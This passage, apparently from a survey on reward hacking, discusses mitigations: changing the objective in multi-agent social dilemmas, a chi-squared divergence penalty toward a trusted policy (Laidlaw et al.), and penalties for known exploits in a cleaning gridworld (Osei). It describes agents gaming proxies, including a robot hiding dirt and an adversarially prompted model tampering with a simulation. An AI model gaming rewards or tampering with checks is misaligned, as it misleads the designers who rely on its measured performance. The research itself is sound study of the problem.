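The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each condition had three runs, and efficiency ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with the measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. In the original set-up of Gallego's later study, Gemini also received all four measures but averaged only 1.93 for efficiency and 0.17 for equality, close to the earlier results for the reward alone. The later runs may have given the model less room to reason, which could explain part of the difference. Gallego also found that an adversarially prompted model could raise reward and the social measures together by tampering with the simulation.

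Changing the objective had a clearer effect than showing more measures. When the coding agent maximised the worst-off agent's return instead of efficiency, the total return from Gemini's programs fell by about 1%, while the worst-off agent went from a loss of 211 to a gain of 290. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change reduced the total by 18%. With Gemma 4 26B, efficiency was higher when the coding agent maximised the worst-off return (1.71) than when it maximised efficiency (0.87), but each figure comes from a single run. Sharing the work through a fixed schedule is easy when one program controls every agent, but separate learners would each also need a reason to take their turn.

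### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach keeps the imperfect reward but limits how far training can move from a policy the designer already trusts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behaviour. They require only that the two rewards have a positive correlation $r$ in the situations the trusted policy encounters. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the trusted policy.

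They measure distance by comparing how often each policy takes each action in each state. Write $\mu_\pi$ for these frequencies under the new policy and $\mu_0$ for those under the trusted one. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1 .$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero when the two policies' frequencies match, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something that was rare under the trusted policy. Suppose cars under the trusted policy spend 1% of their time stopped on a slip road. If a new policy raises this to 10% and reduces everything else in proportion, $\chi^2$ is about 0.8. At 50%, it is about 24.

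Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25, the true reward rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 1, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward might fall.

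They turned this into a penalty on divergence and tested it in the traffic, epidemic and blood-glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. They also tested it on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
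|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the trusted policy every time, and adding the penalty always did better, though the improvement was small in the epidemic simulation. In the glucose simulation, penalising only differences in actions did not help, because slightly smaller insulin doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels.

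The table shows the best penalty strength for each simulation, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by comparing strengths using the true reward. A designer who lacks a measure of the true objective can't make this comparison. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the proxy's correlation with the true objective.

None of these experiments involves several learners, and the theorem covers a single agent in an environment that doesn't change. In a social dilemma, the situations an agent meets also depend on how the others learn, so it can face unfamiliar ones even if it stays close to the trusted policy. The designer may also lack a good trusted policy. The bound applies only if the new policy does only things that the trusted policy sometimes does. If the trusted agents in Cleanup never clean, the bound doesn't cover agents that start cleaning.

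### Penalising known exploits

A designer who knows how agents game a reward can penalise or forbid those actions. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using one robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty to a sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

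The robot trained on the proxy hid two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 for each unit hidden and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. Hiding a unit raises the sensor's count by 1, so it now lowers the total reward by 1. The new robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four units, and the final sensor reading was the same as before.

The penalties cover every way of raising this sensor's count without delivering dirt to the bin. Dirt that disappears from view has reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed with the robot, so the rise in the count equals deliveries plus penalised events. If the designer allowed at most $K$ penalised events, deliveries would be at least the rise in the count minus $K$. Osei proved this but didn't train an agent under a hard limit.

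The results all come from one layout, and they don't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the robot's memory during training and its deliveries fell back toward those of the first robot, so the penalties alone may not have been enough. Osei reports that the final robot no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper's totals include one penalised event and no hidden dirt, so the robot must have ended the episode still carrying a unit.

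Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Osei could list every exploit because one robot on a small grid has few options. Several learners can also exploit a reward through actions that look harmless one at a time, such as the apple swaps that earn two agents a generosity bonus. A designer could stop the swaps by basing the bonus on the net number of apples an agent gives away. But two agents that take turns helping each other when one is short of food would then lose the bonus too.
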